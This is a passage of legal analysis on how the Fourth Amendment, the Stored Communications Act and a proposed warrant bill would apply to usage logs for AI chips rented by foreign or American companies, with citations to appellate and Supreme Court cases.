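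Later courts have been unsympathetic to this kind of argument. In *United States v. Mohamud* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the government needed no warrant to collect a foreigner's emails under section 702, even when collecting them inside the United States, reasoning that the target's location mattered rather than the place of collection. The Second Circuit took a similar view in *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019). Both cases involved foreign intelligence, so a court might treat an ordinary criminal investigation differently. There is perhaps a 15% chance that an appeals court would give the Singapore company the same Fourth Amendment rights as an American one.

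An American group can also lose some constitutional protection by operating through a foreign subsidiary. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign affiliates of American charities had no First Amendment rights abroad, because they were legally separate from the charities. An American developer that rents chips through a Singapore subsidiary could face the same problem if it tried to assert the subsidiary's rights.

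The Singapore company has statutory protection in an ordinary investigation. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the 1986 law containing the Stored Communications Act protected an Indian citizen's emails on US servers. On that reasoning, prosecutors would need a section 2703(d) order for the Singapore company's detailed logs, as they would for the start-up's.

That protection may disappear if the chips are abroad and a foreign company runs them. Suppose the start-up rents from a Norwegian provider with no US business. The provider could give its usage logs to American officials without breaking the Stored Communications Act, although Norwegian law or the contract might forbid it. As an American company, the start-up would keep its Fourth Amendment rights, but they would be weaker abroad. In a 2008 case about the bombings of two US embassies in East Africa,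 the Second Circuit held that a search of an American's property overseas must be reasonable but doesn't need a warrant.

H.R. 8470's warrant rule isn't limited to Americans, so it could cover the Singapore company's records in Ohio. The bill gives a right to sue only to US citizens and people within US jurisdiction, which might exclude the company. The government would object that it wants these records mainly because of foreign militaries and chip smugglers. Agencies often need to act before they can show probable cause of a crime, and training a model for a foreign army may not be a crime at all. This argument is stronger for intelligence work than for an ordinary fraud case, where prosecutors can use the same court order for either customer.
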